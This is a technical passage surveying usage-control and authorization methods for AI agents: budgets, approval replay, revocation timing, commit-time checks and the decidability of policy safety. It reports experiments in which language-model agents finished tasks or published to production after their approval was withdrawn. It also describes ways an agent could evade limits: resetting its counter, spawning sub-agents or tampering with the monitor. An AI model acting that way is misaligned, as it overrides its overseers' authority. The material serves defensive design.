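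A proof may depend on several consumable credentials with different ratifiers. Buying a cinema ticket uses up both money and a seat, and the buyer should not lose her money if no seat is left. The ratifiers therefore run a protocol, borrowed from research on signing contracts, which ensures that either all of them record the use or none do. In the version that Bowers and colleagues built, the number of messages grows with the cube of the number of ratifiers, although they expected a typical proof to need at most two consumable credentials. The protocol protects the credentials only until ratification. If a baseball game is rained out after the ticket holder has used her ticket, somebody has to reimburse her by other means.

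### Agents that repeat an approved action

AI agents make this old problem more common because they often retry or replan when a tool returns an unclear result. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose user has confirmed one transfer of $500. The system issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. The system would reject the old token, but it treats the retry as a new request and issues a new token, and the user pays twice. Xu and colleagues call this *semantic replay* because the agent reuses the user's approval with a new token.

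They tested how often agents make such requests by giving models from three families 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. These figures show that a system has to expect repeats whenever a result is unclear, but not how often agents repeat actions in ordinary work, since every run included an uncertain outcome. A control that tracked only which tokens had been used issued a fresh token for every repeat.

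Their remedy, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of each approval, identified by the action and the user's confirmation. A repeated request leads back to the same record. Each permitted use then goes through three stages:

1. *Issued*: the approval exists and the user can still revoke it.
2. *Prepared*: an atomic compare-and-swap has admitted one request and assigned it an idempotency key. Revocation now comes too late.
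3. *Committed*: the tool has returned a receipt with the same key.

If the system crashes between the second and third stages, it retries with the same key. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process in 12,000 tests and found no duplicate effects, as long as the receiving system recognized the keys. When the receiving system ignored them, some actions happened twice. A second design, which kept the whole record on a server instead of sending the agent's software a signed copy of its terms, gave the same protection, so the stored record matters more than the form of the token.

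The record works only if the system recognizes when two differently written calls are the same action. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, 13.9% initially went unrecognized, and rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. The system must also recognize when a repeat is legitimate. A customer who is owed two equal refunds needs two confirmations, or one that covers two payments.

Agenra's approvals are stricter. Each one applies to an exact call and is used up before the tool runs, so an agent needs a new approval if it edits an email after a reviewer has approved it or if its first attempt fails. CapLease lets the original attempt finish, which is more useful where the payment system supports idempotency keys. Neither kind of approval replaces the refund agent's budget. If A and B each held a valid approval for a different $300 refund, CapLease would correctly treat them as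 two approved actions, but the company would still need an atomic check on the total.

### Who may change the counter

A usage limit doesn't restrict a subject that can reset its own counter. Park and Sandhu note that any system based on attributes needs a trusted source for their values, and that mutable attributes "must also be modifiable in a trusted way". For the refund agent, only the gateway should be able to reduce the budget, and only an administrator should be able to raise it. If the agent's database account could write to the table that holds the budget, the agent could bypass the limit without making a forbidden refund request.

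The contract-signing protocol of Bowers and colleagues may need a trusted third party to settle disputes between ratifiers. They warn against giving this job to the program requesting access, because it could cheat in that role to gain unlimited use of a single-use credential.

An agent may also escape a limit by obtaining a new counter. If the company gave every subject its own $500 budget, the agent could get more money by starting more sub-agents. CapLease prevents the same problem with approvals by deducting each delegated use from the parent's allowance. Attaching the counter to an object creates a similar gap. The CD limit in the table above comes from Apple's early iTunes policy, which counted how many times an identical list of songs was burned, so changing one song would have started a new count.

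Other attributes need the same protection, because the refund rule also depends on the mark showing that a customer was overcharged and on the amount due. An agent that could edit customer records could make any customer eligible. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of such bad information by falsely labelling tools as read-only when they could make changes. Unsafe actions then got through in 97.1% of 9,584 test cases, and in none when the descriptions were accurate. They also assume that nobody can return the stored record to an earlier state. Restoring it from yesterday's backup would make every approval used since the backup available again.

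Shivakumar and colleagues let the agent request actions but not change the policy, issue approvals or register values. They enforce this boundary inside a single Python process, which they acknowledge does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that can run its own code in that process could tamper with the monitor, so the company would have to run such an agent in a separate process with no write access to the gateway's records.

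## Re-checking and revoking access during use

With a correct budget, the gateway can decide whether the refund agent may start a payment. The rule on customer records also covers when a use must end, since the agent has to stop reading when the task closes, even halfway through a record. To enforce this, the gateway must track each use after permitting it, detect when the task has closed, and stop the agent in time.

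### The states of a usage session

Zhang and colleagues model each use as a session that is always in one of six states. The subject can request access or end it, and the system can permit, deny or revoke it.

| State | What brings the session there | Updates that may run |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Nothing has happened yet | None |
| Requesting | The subject asks for access | Pre-updates, such as deducting a price |
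| Denied | The system refuses the request | Pre-updates, such as counting a failed attempt |
| Accessing | The system permits the request | Ongoing updates, such as metering time |
| Revoked | The system stops the use | Post-updates |
| Ended | The subject finishes the use | Post-updates |

Suppose the agent asks at 10:58 to read a long customer record, which the database sends page by page. The session moves from initial to requesting. The gateway finds that the task is open and allows the read, so the session moves to accessing. If the agent reaches the last page at 10:59, it finishes the use and the session ends. If pages are still arriving when the supervisor closes the task at 11:00, the gateway revokes the session. If the supervisor reopens the task, the agent has to make a new request.

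The updates can differ depending on whether a session ends normally or is revoked. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system might add the session's length to the user's total usage time after a normal end, but record the time and reason after a revocation so that auditors can review them.

Their rule for authorizations before use tests the attributes when the subject makes the request, and the attributes don't have to keep passing the test until the system grants permission. They considered testing at the moment of permission instead, or requiring the test to hold throughout. But a pre-update can make the test that allowed it fail. For example, an agent with $300 left may refund $180, but after the gateway deducts the money, the remaining $120 would not pass the same test. However, the system can miss an unrelated change between request and permission unless the policy also has an ongoing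 check.

Once the session is in the accessing state, the model requires the system to revoke access as soon as an ongoing test fails. Zhang and colleagues assume that every action takes effect instantly, and they leave late and failed updates to ordinary logging and recovery.

### Choosing which user to stop

One user's request can end another user's session. In an example from Park and Sandhu, at most ten people may use an object at once, but the system must grant every new request, so the arrival of an eleventh user forces it to stop somebody. The object has an attribute listing its current users. If the policy is to stop the earliest session, the system proceeds as follows:

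1. A pre-update adds the newcomer to the list and records her starting time.
2. The list now has eleven names, so the ongoing test (no more than ten) fails, and the system revokes the session with the earliest starting time.
3. A post-update removes that user from the list and clears his starting time.

The attributes required depend on how the system chooses which user loses access. Suppose an eleventh user arrives at 10:00, when the ten existing users include Ana, Ben and Chloe.

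| Session to stop | Attributes of each user | When the system updates them | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | Starting time | Before and after the use | Ana, who started at 9:00 and has worked without a break |
| Longest idle | Busy or idle status, and idle time | Before and during the use | Ben, who started at 9:30 and left his desk at 9:40 |
| Greatest total use | Time spent in all earlier sessions | After the use | Chloe, who started at 9:50 but has used the object for 40 hours in the past |

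The first policy requires only one timestamp per session. The second requires the system to monitor all ten users continuously, and the third requires a record that is kept after each session ends.

Zhang and colleagues' rules for these policies do not always match their descriptions of them. They describe idle time as continuous, but their rule never resets it when the user returns to work, so it could stop somebody who is busy now but has taken many short breaks. Their rule for total use counts only completed sessions, as they acknowledge, so a first-time user who has been connected for six hours has a total of zero. This rule also compares the user requesting access with those already connected. If her total is the greatest, the system admits her and immediately revokes her access, which defeats the purpose of granting every new request. They also leave out tie-breaking, so two users who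 share the earliest starting time would both lose access.

### How long stale access lasts

In the ten-user example, the change that triggers a revocation passes through the monitor. But the supervisor closes the refund task in a separate system, so the gateway needs a way to detect the change. It can *poll* the task system, checking the status at regular intervals, or the task system can *push* a notice when the status changes.

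Let *P* be the interval between polls, and *d* the delay between the task system reading the status and the gateway stopping the agent. If the supervisor is equally likely to close the task at any moment between two polls, the wait for the next poll lies between 0 and *P* and averages *P*/2. The agent therefore keeps its access after the task has closed for:

average stale access = *P*/2 + *d*

longest stale access = *P* + *d*

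With a pushed notice there is no wait for a poll, so stale access lasts only for the delivery delay.

Suppose the gateway polls every 5 minutes and the delay is 10 seconds. Stale access then lasts 2 minutes 40 seconds on average and 5 minutes 10 seconds at most. If the agent reads a customer record every 2 seconds, it reads an average of 80 records, and at most 155, after the task closes. A pushed notice with the same delay would limit this to 5 records.

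The upper limit holds only if every poll succeeds, since each lost poll adds another 5 minutes. Polling can also miss a change if the supervisor closes the task and reopens it before the next poll. Pushing avoids both problems and the 288 polls a day, but a lost notice leaves the agent with access indefinitely, because the gateway can't distinguish a lost notice from a task that is still open. A cautious design uses pushed notices for speed and occasional polls as a backup. It treats a failed poll as if the task had closed, so an outage of the task system also stops legitimate work.

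More frequent polling costs more but reduces the harm from stale access. If each poll costs *k*, tasks close at an average rate of *λ* per minute, and each minute of stale access does harm worth *L*, the expected cost per minute is:

*C*(*P*) = *k*/*P* + *λL*(*P*/2 + *d*)

This is lowest when *P* = √(2*k*/(*λL*)). For example, if a poll costs a tenth of a cent, a task closes once every 500 minutes and a minute of stale access costs $1, the best interval is one minute. Polling every 5 minutes would cost 2.6 times as much, excluding the cost of delivery delay, which is the same at any interval. The calculation assumes that harm grows steadily with time, which is reasonable for reading records but not for payments, because one wrong refund can do all its damage in a second.

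When the systems belong to different organizations, they need a common format for notices, which the OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) supplies. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes CAEP as standardizing security-event signals that cooperating services can use to reduce access. The receiving service has to act on the signal to end a session, so the delay *d* includes that service's response time.

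### Leaving the check to the agent

Instead of using this machinery, a company could tell the agent when to stop. Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this approach in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. Five models carried out 18 tasks that involved changing data on a service. The system prompt allowed a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authorization.

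| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the runs. The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were, since their ordinary tools could have revealed only 14 of the 36 changes. The other two columns cover notices, which resemble pushing, and a status tool, which resembles polling. Notices worked well for the three stronger models. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT used it after the change in 34 runs, and Sonnet in 12. Notices came too late in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, because the model had already sent the write together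 with its preparatory step.

The tasks were synthetic and each ran once per condition, so the exact rates may not carry over to real work. But the results support keeping the decision in the gateway and treating notices to the agent as a way to avoid wasted effort.

### What revocation cannot take back

When the gateway revokes the agent's access at 11:00, it withholds the remaining pages of the record. The agent still has the pages it has read, and may have copied them into its notes or the exported list. Santos-Grueiro excludes information already disclosed from his design's guarantees, because a system can control disclosure only when it sends the data.

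Revoking access also does not undo completed actions. If the agent paid a refund at 10:59, closing the task a minute later does not return the money. The company would need a second transaction to recover it, and the customer may already have spent it.

For a payment, the system has to check authority no later than the moment the effect becomes final. Santos-Grueiro calls this the commit boundary, the last point at which the system can withhold the effect.

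### Authorization at the moment of commitment

An owner can withdraw an approval between the final check and the write, so checking just before the write is not enough. Santos-Grueiro had agents update tickets in one service based on approvals stored in another. Some versions of the workflow read both services again before writing. They caught approvals that had already been withdrawn, but let through every write whose approval was withdrawn after the final check. The service applying the change has to check the approval in the same atomic operation, like the one that stops two sub-agents from spending the same budget.

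His proposal, *commit-time authorization*, requires five things to be true when that operation runs:

- A live approval covers the exact effect.
- The facts on which the approval depended are still current.
- Any earlier steps it required are complete.
- The request matches the approved target, operation and content.
- Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that produced the request.

All five must come from the same justification. Suppose approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a ticket. The ticket then advances to version 8, and its owner issues approval 4 for version 8 but soon revokes it. Approval 3 is still live and version 8 is current, so a system that checked these facts separately would allow a change to version 8, although no live approval covers it.

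When approvals and tickets belong to separate services, no single operation spans both. Instead, the approval service issues a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact effect, and the ticket service uses it up as it makes the change. If the owner withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued but before it is used, the reservation remains usable until it expires. Santos-Grueiro compares this to earlier research on *stale-safe* properties, which limit how out of date an attribute may be when a system relies on it. Choosing the reservation's lifetime involves a trade-off much like choosing a polling interval. In a desktop test with sixteen workers sharing one client process, almost no writes succeeded with 100-millisecond reservations, because the median delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds. With 10-second reservations, every write to a separate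 target succeeded, but a withdrawn approval could remain effective for about 10 seconds.

Machine-checked proofs show that every committed effect in the model has a complete, current justification. They assume that the policy lists every relevant fact, that all effects pass through the protected service, and that the services issuing evidence are honest. The experiments tested working implementations. In one, agents fixed software bugs and published the result. After the agent had read its permission to publish to production, the owner revoked that permission without telling the agent. GPT, Fable and Sonnet still published to production in all 12 runs where the service checked only the state of the code. With the commit-time check, they never published to production, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a separately approved test area, as their instructions allowed.

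It is unsurprising that no violations occurred, since the service enforced the same rule that defined a violation. The check also allowed all 12 legitimate publications by these models, which is more informative. In separate timing tests, Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler program enforcing the same policy, for operations taking about 50 milliseconds.

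Santos-Grueiro also examined 17 published security advisories for three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as a script rewritten after the user approved it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments hidden from the user. Repeating the original check would not have caught these mismatches. Thirteen of the advisories concern one product, so they can't show how common either fault is.

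Shajari uses a simpler test for out-of-date authorizations. The system gives the agent's authority a version number, called an *authority epoch*, and increases it whenever that authority changes. Each authorized action carries the epoch under which the system approved it, and the gateway rejects the action if that epoch is no longer current. For example, the system might authorize a trade under epoch 41 and queue it. If the system then reduces the agent's trading limit, the epoch becomes 42, and the gateway rejects the queued trade until the system authorizes it again.

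The comparison is quick but coarse, because one number covers all of an agent's permissions. A change to one permission therefore invalidates pending actions under the others. Even an increase in authority invalidates pending actions, since the gateway accepts only an exact match.

Shajari tested the epochs in a prototype trading system with a simulated broker. The gateway rejected an order authorized under epoch 1 after the epoch had advanced to 2, and the broker received no call. The test sent the old order directly to the gateway rather than through a queue. The broker did not check the epoch, so the epoch could change between the gateway's check and the trade. Shajari specifies stronger designs for that case, including an atomic check by the broker, but they remain untested.

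### When the agent changes

The checks described so far can all pass even when the agent is no longer the one the company authorized. Suppose the company replaces the language model behind the refund agent at 10:00. The task is still open and $150 remains in the budget, so the gateway keeps approving refunds for a system the supervisor has never assessed.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that each grant of authority should fix two things in advance. A *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change that the grant can survive. An *effect ceiling*, *B*, is the set of all effects that the grant can ever permit. If the system proposes to activate the set of permissions *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ at time *t*, the agent actually receives:

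*P*ₜ = *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ *B*

The sign ∩ means that the agent gets only the permissions in both sets. The company might set a ceiling of $500 in refunds, activate only $100 at first, and allow more after the agent has worked accurately for a while. The agent would need a new grant to go above $500, however accurate its work had been. The envelope applies whatever the amount. If it does not include a change of model, the replacement at 10:00 suspends the grant, and the gateway refuses even a $5 refund.

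Zhang and Zhang identify six kinds of change that may matter:

- what controls the agent's behaviour, such as its model, instructions or memory
- its tools and credentials
- its delegation of work to other agents
- the phase of the task
- its trust in outside content, as when text from an email becomes a stored instruction
- the mechanisms that enforce the policy

A task can enter a new phase without any change to the agent. A programming agent needs more dangerous permissions when it moves from testing code to deploying it, but comparing its software and tools before and after would not reveal the new phase.

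They also limit what a good record can prove. An agent's test results may justify activating more of its permissions, but if the agent can produce those results itself, so can an attacker who controls it. The security guarantee is then only as tight as the ceiling on the agent's permissions. Their main theorem is that every effect stays within a ceiling that some user approved, provided that a monitor the agent cannot alter sees every effect, delegated permissions stay within a user's ceiling, and no tool does more than its request indicates.

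This work contains definitions and proofs but no measurements. Zhang and Zhang say a study should measure, among other things, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and much of the proposal's practical value depends on that rate. A strict envelope would require constant reauthorization for an agent that updates its memory after every conversation, while a loose one might admit a harmful instruction.

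Shajari's prototype provides some experimental evidence on the related idea that authority should shrink when the evidence supporting it no longer applies. In one scenario, a trading agent faced market conditions in which nobody had evaluated it. The agent and its credentials had not changed, and its earlier evaluation was still a valid record of its performance in normal markets. The system reduced the agent's maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000, withdrew its permission to trade live, and allowed it only to propose simulated trades for human approval. The agent regained its authority when normal conditions returned. Replacing the agent's model also reduced its authority, but changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect.

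The size of the reduction depended on the policy. Given the same facts, a more tolerant policy left the agent trading live with a $5,000 limit. These were controlled tests of programmed rules in one field, so they show that the software followed its rules but not that the limits were safe. Shajari's proposals for agents that learn during use, for monitoring their behaviour and for delegation are untested designs. The prototype also responds only to dependencies that its designer has declared. If an undeclared dependency changes, the epoch stays the same and the gateway continues to accept the old authorization.

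## Formal specification and the decidability of the safety problem

The refund policy is short enough to check by reading. For a larger policy, an administrator needs a notation with an exact meaning and a way to find out whether some sequence of permitted uses could give an agent a right that nobody meant it to have. Researchers have developed such a notation, but they have also proved that no program can determine for every policy whether such a sequence exists.

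### Policies as formulas about time

Zhang and colleagues wrote their 2005 policies in an extension of the temporal logic of actions, which Leslie Lamport designed for specifying systems with many interacting parts. A *state* gives every attribute a value, and a *behaviour* is an infinite sequence of states. An action describes how one state leads to the next, with a prime marking the new value, as in budget′ = budget − 120. □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". Lamport's logic has no operators for the past, so Zhang and colleagues added some, including ◆, which means "at some earlier moment".

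In this notation, the rule that the refund agent *a* must stop reading a customer record *d* when the task closes is:

□(¬(task = open) ∧ state(*a*, *d*, read) = accessing → revokeaccess(*a*, *d*, read))

Read aloud, this is: "At every moment, if the task is not open and the agent is reading the record, the system revokes the access." The rule for starting to read looks backwards:

permitaccess(*a*, *d*, read) → ◆(tryaccess(*a*, *d*, read) ∧ task = open)

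"If the system permits the reading, then at some earlier moment the agent asked for it and the task was open." The brackets put both conditions under one ◆, so they must hold at the same moment. With a separate ◆ for each, the agent could ask while the task was closed and get access if the task opened before the system answered. Zhang and colleagues use a separate ◆ for each obligation, because a user may accept a licence at one moment and fill in a form at another.

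They build all policies from eight templates, two for decisions and six for updates. Their completeness theorem is that these templates can express every UCON policy, which they describe as "trivially true by definition" because they made the templates by collecting the parts of the core models. They also prove a soundness theorem: if a policy uses each template at most once, at least one system satisfies all its rules. They prove this by constructing such a system, with ten states that cover refusal, revocation and a normal end.

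Both theorems are weaker than their names suggest. In logic, a proof system is sound if it proves only true statements and complete if it proves all of them, but there is no proof system here. Soundness here means only that the rules don't contradict each other, and a system in which nobody ever requests access would satisfy them all. Neither theorem helps an administrator find out whether her policy does what she wants.

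The language also has gaps. Each policy describes a single session, so the formulas do not capture two sub-agents spending the same budget at once. Subjects and objects must exist before the request, so a policy cannot describe the creation of the exported list. The rule for updates after a use, endaccess → ◇postupdate, sets no deadline other than the same subject's next request for the same object. A music library could therefore postpone charging a member for a song until she next asked for that song, even if she played hundreds of others first.

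### The safety problem

The *safety problem* is to determine whether a given subject can ever obtain a given right over a given object, starting from a known state and following the policy. If it can, the right "leaks". This is different from enforcing a safety property, which concerns a system's behaviour. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1976 that the safety problem is *undecidable* for the access matrix, meaning that no program can solve it correctly for every set of rules and every starting state.

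Mutable attributes make safety analysis even harder. In an access matrix, reading a file changes nobody's rights, so an analyst only has to trace the commands that edit cells. In usage control, any ordinary use may enable another, as when a nurse earns the right to take part in operations by observing them. One subject's use can also change an object's attributes and so allow another subject to use that object.

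Zhang, Sandhu and Parisi-Presicce were the first to study the safety problem for UCON, in *Safety Analysis of Usage Control Authorization Models* (2006). The temporal logic was unsuitable because it describes the details of one session, whereas a leak may result from a long series of sessions. They therefore treated each use as one indivisible step and assumed that uses happen one after another. A policy in their model has a test on attributes, a right granted if the test succeeds, and a list of changes that follow, which may create or destroy an object or update an attribute. The model covers only authorizations checked before use.

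Whether a program can always decide safety in this model depends mainly on how many values an attribute can take and whether subjects can create new objects.

| Attributes | New objects | Is safety decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unlimited | No |
| Finite | None | Yes |
| Finite | Unlimited | Yes, but at high cost |
| One infinite attribute with unrestricted updates | None | No |
| Identifiers only, each written once | Unlimited | Claimed, but the proof appears to fail |
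| Identifiers written once, and one finite attribute | Unlimited | No |

### A policy that works as a computer

Zhang and colleagues proved the general problem undecidable by writing a policy that imitates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape is an object whose attributes record its symbol, the cell to its left, whether it is currently the last cell, and the machine's state if the machine is reading it.

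Suppose that a machine in mode *q*, reading the symbol *x*, should write *y*, move one cell to the left and change to mode *p*. If *o*₁ is the cell to the left of *o*₂, the policy is:

left(*o*₂) = *o*₁ ∧ mode(*o*₂) = *q* ∧ symbol(*o*₂) = *x* → permit(*o*₁, *o*₂, moveleft)

In the policy for a move to the left, the updates clear the mode of *o*₂, set its symbol to *y* and set the mode of *o*₁ to *p*. Similar policies handle moves to the right and create a new object when the machine moves past the last cell. Only one cell has a mode at any moment, so the permitted uses follow the steps of the machine.

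A final policy grants a special right only if the machine reaches its accepting mode. A program that could always decide whether this right leaks could also decide whether any Turing machine reaches its accepting mode, which is impossible. The construction relies on creating an unlimited number of objects and storing their identities in an attribute that can take infinitely many values.

### Counting states when attributes are finite

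If every attribute has finitely many possible values and nobody can create objects, the system has finitely many states. A program can start from the initial state, try every policy on every pair of objects, and continue until it finds no new states. The right leaks if any state the program reached permits it.

For example, suppose that three agents each have a budget from $0 to $500 in steps of $100 and a task that is either open or closed. Each agent has 6 × 2 = 12 possible states, so the system has 12³ = 1,728 states, which a computer can check almost instantly. Zhang and colleagues showed that the search takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows very fast. Ten such agents have about 62 billion states. Smaller budget steps also increase the number of states. With steps of $10, three agents have 1,061,208 states, and with steps of one cent they have about a quadrillion.

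Zhang and colleagues also allowed some creation, under conditions designed to keep the number of new objects finite. No chain of further creations may lead from a new object's attribute values back to those of its parent. Each creation must also change the parent's attribute values in a way that no later update can reverse. A music CD that its owner may copy ten times meets both conditions. Each copy reduces the number of copies still allowed from the original, and the new disc has no licence, so nobody can copy it.

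### Finite attributes with unlimited objects

In 2016, Rajkumar and Sandhu removed these conditions in *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Finite Attribute Domains*. Policies test only attribute values, so two objects with the same values are interchangeable. An analyst doesn't need to track every object, only which pairs of value combinations can occur together. In their example of a ball game, one attribute has four values and another has three, which makes 12 combinations and 144 ordered pairs. Uses that create an object add 12 more entries, one for each combination the subject can have, because only the subject exists beforehand. The total is 156 however many players and balls the game creates.

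Rajkumar and Sandhu then argue that if one more step produces no new pair, no later step can produce one either. This is wrong. Suppose a shop lets customers merge two vouchers of the same level, which raises one by a level and cancels the other. The shop starts with eight vouchers at level 0. The fifth merge produces no pair that fewer merges could not, but the sixth can leave two vouchers at level 2, which is a new pair. Rajkumar and Sandhu overlook pairs in which one object has just changed and the other took no part in the step.

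The mistake affects the search procedure, which stops after one step for each possible pair of values and each single value. With 128 vouchers and levels from 0 to 7, reaching level 7 takes 127 merges. The eight levels and "cancelled" make nine possible values, so the procedure stops after 81 + 9 = 90 steps and wrongly reports that no voucher can ever reach level 7.

The problem can still be decided by reducing it to the coverability problem for Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent processes. Algorithms that solve coverability have existed for decades. The net has a box for each combination of attribute values and a token for each object, placed in the box that matches its values. A use moves one or two tokens between boxes, and a creation adds a token. The right leaks if tokens can ever occupy a pair of boxes that permits it.

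Such an analysis can require a great deal of computation. Rajkumar and Sandhu report that the safety problem for this model is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for problems this hard. Rajkumar and Sandhu only sketch their proof, which translates logical formulas containing "for all" and "there exists" into policies, so that deciding safety would also decide whether the formula is true. They found only very restricted special cases that can be solved efficiently, such as a version with true-or-false attributes and limited updates.

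### One unlimited attribute is enough

An infinite attribute makes the problem undecidable even if nobody can create objects. Rajkumar first proved this in his 2012 doctoral thesis, and Rajkumar and Sandhu outline the proof in *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Identifier Attribute Domains*. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of strings, the solver must choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that joining the first strings gives the same result as joining the second strings. No program can decide for every list whether such a sequence exists.

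Take the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a). The system has one subject *s* and one object *o*, each with a text attribute, str, that starts empty. The policy has three commands:

1. Append "a" to str(*s*) and "ab" to str(*o*).
2. Append "ba" to str(*s*) and "a" to str(*o*).
3. Grant the right *r* if str(*s*) = str(*o*) and neither is empty.

The subject can use these commands in any order.

| Command used | str(*s*) | str(*o*) | Can *s* obtain *r*? |
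|---|---|---|---|
| None | (empty) | (empty) | No |
| Command 1 | a | ab | No |
| Command 2 | aba | aba | Yes |

The right leaks after two steps. If the subject had started with command 2, the strings would have begun with different letters and could never have matched. The answer is easy to find for these two pairs, but the same construction works for any list of pairs. A program that could always decide whether *r* leaks would therefore solve Post's problem. A search through longer and longer sequences will eventually find a leak if there is one, but it may never end if there is none.

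This system has only two objects, fewer than the earlier example with three agents and 1,728 states, but it has infinitely many states because its text attributes can grow without limit. If the policy capped them at, say, 20 letters, the number of states would be finite.

### Attributes that name other objects

Attributes with a finite set of possible values cannot express every useful policy. For example, a policy might allow only the agent that started a sub-agent to stop it. The system must then store the starter's identity with the sub-agent, and if agents can start unlimited sub-agents, that attribute needs unlimited values. Rajkumar and Sandhu therefore studied a model in which all attributes hold identifiers. The system can write to each attribute only once, policies can only test whether an attribute is empty and whether two attributes are equal, and arithmetic is not allowed.

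This still allows some useful rules, such as requiring two different examiners to mark each exam paper. The system stores the first examiner's identifier in an attribute and permits a second marking only by someone with a different identifier. Empty attributes can also serve as a counter. A student who may change advisers twice starts with two empty attributes, and each change fills one.

Rajkumar and Sandhu claim that safety is decidable in this model. In their proof, they track which combinations of tests some pair of objects can pass, and assume that if one step adds no new combination, no later step will. This assumption is wrong, as it was in their earlier proof, and here the result itself appears to be false, because the model can simulate a machine with two counters. Such a machine follows a fixed program that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test for zero, and is known to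 be as powerful as a Turing machine.

The policy imitates the program by representing each counter as a chain of objects, with the length of the chain as the counter's value. Each object stores the identifier of the one before it. For each step of the program, the policy creates an object that stores the identifiers of the last objects in both chains. It records the current line of the program by filling the attribute for that line. To add one, the policy creates a new object at the end of a chain. To subtract one, it copies the identifier of the previous object in the chain. To test for zero, it checks whether the last object has a predecessor. No step overwrites an attribute or uses arithmetic on identifiers. A policy that grants a right when the program reaches its last line would leak that right exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts.

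Rajkumar and Sandhu prove that safety becomes undecidable if the model also has one finite attribute that policies can update freely. They conclude that two models that are each decidable can be undecidable when combined, and leave open which restrictions would allow a useful combination. The counter machine suggests that restrictions on the identifiers are necessary even without the finite attribute.

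### Authorization during use

The results so far concern checks made before a use. Checks during a use are harder to analyze because uses can overlap, and a single use may never end or may create unlimited objects while it continues. In 2006, Zhang and colleagues left this case to future work, noting that the next state can depend on whether a subject ended a use or the system revoked it.

Rajkumar and Sandhu describe two partial results. In 2009, Zhigang, Jiandong and Yuguang showed that safety is decidable for a version of ongoing authorization with finite attributes and no object creation. In 2012, Ranise and Armando translated another version into a decidable branch of logic. Their version allows attributes with infinitely many values, but no arithmetic in updates and no new subjects, so it would exclude an agent that subtracts refunds from an unlimited balance or starts sub-agents.

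### What an engineer can conclude

Undecidability means that no single program can answer the safety question for all policies, but we can still prove that a particular policy is safe. For the refund agent, the proof takes a few lines, even with budgets in cents and any number of customers. The amount paid plus the remaining budget starts at $500. Each refund increases the amount paid and reduces the remaining budget by the same amount, so the sum stays at $500. The policy never lets the remaining budget fall below zero, so the agent can never pay out more than $500.

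When a policy is too complicated for such an argument, an engineer can make automatic analysis easier by giving attributes a small set of values and fixing the number of agents. For instance, she might record a budget in steps of $10 and allow at most three sub-agents. She should also avoid rules that compare text of unlimited length or let agents build chains of references to each other. If the state space is still too large, a bounded search can look for leaks within a limited number of steps, but it can miss leaks that take more steps. Mohawk, a tool for finding errors in role-based policies, uses a bounded search.

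The models also leave out much of what happens in a real system. For example, they assume that uses never overlap, so they don't capture the race condition in which two sub-agents overspend a shared budget. The proof above makes the same assumption, so it holds only if the gateway checks and updates the budget atomically.

The analysis also excludes administrators' actions. In the CD example, Zhang and colleagues include the customer's spending in the system but not the card payments that restore her credit. A finding that a right cannot leak therefore holds only until somebody changes an attribute by hand. The analyst must either repeat the analysis after each such change or include the administrator's actions in the model.

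Conditions are missing from the model because the values they test change for reasons outside it. An analyst can include a simple condition as a finite attribute that may change at any moment, as in the example with open and closed tasks. Obligations are harder to add because a policy might then need to refer to more than two parties, as Zhang and colleagues point out. None of these decidability results covers the refund agent's duties to notify a supervisor and to delete the exported list.

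## Why a blocking monitor cannot enforce an obligation

The refund agent must notify a supervisor within an hour of a large refund and delete an exported list within 24 hours. The gateway enforces the company's other rules by refusing requests and stopping uses, but blocking an action does not make the agent send a message or delete a file. A faster gateway or a better-written policy would not help, because the limit comes from the kind of requirement. Computer scientists have worked out which requirements a blocking monitor can enforce, using a distinction they first drew for proving programs correct.

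### Safety and liveness properties

Leslie Lamport distinguished safety from liveness in 1977. Alpern and Schneider defined liveness formally in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A *property* is the set of runs that meet some requirement.

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Formally, *P* is a safety property if every run *σ* outside *P* has a beginning that already rules out compliance:

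*σ* ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every *β*, *σ*ᵢ*β* ∉ *P*

Here *σ*ᵢ is the first *i* states of the run, and *σ*ᵢ*β* is those states followed by the infinite sequence *β*. For example, once the agent has spent $501 on a budget of $500, nothing it does later can make the run comply with the limit.

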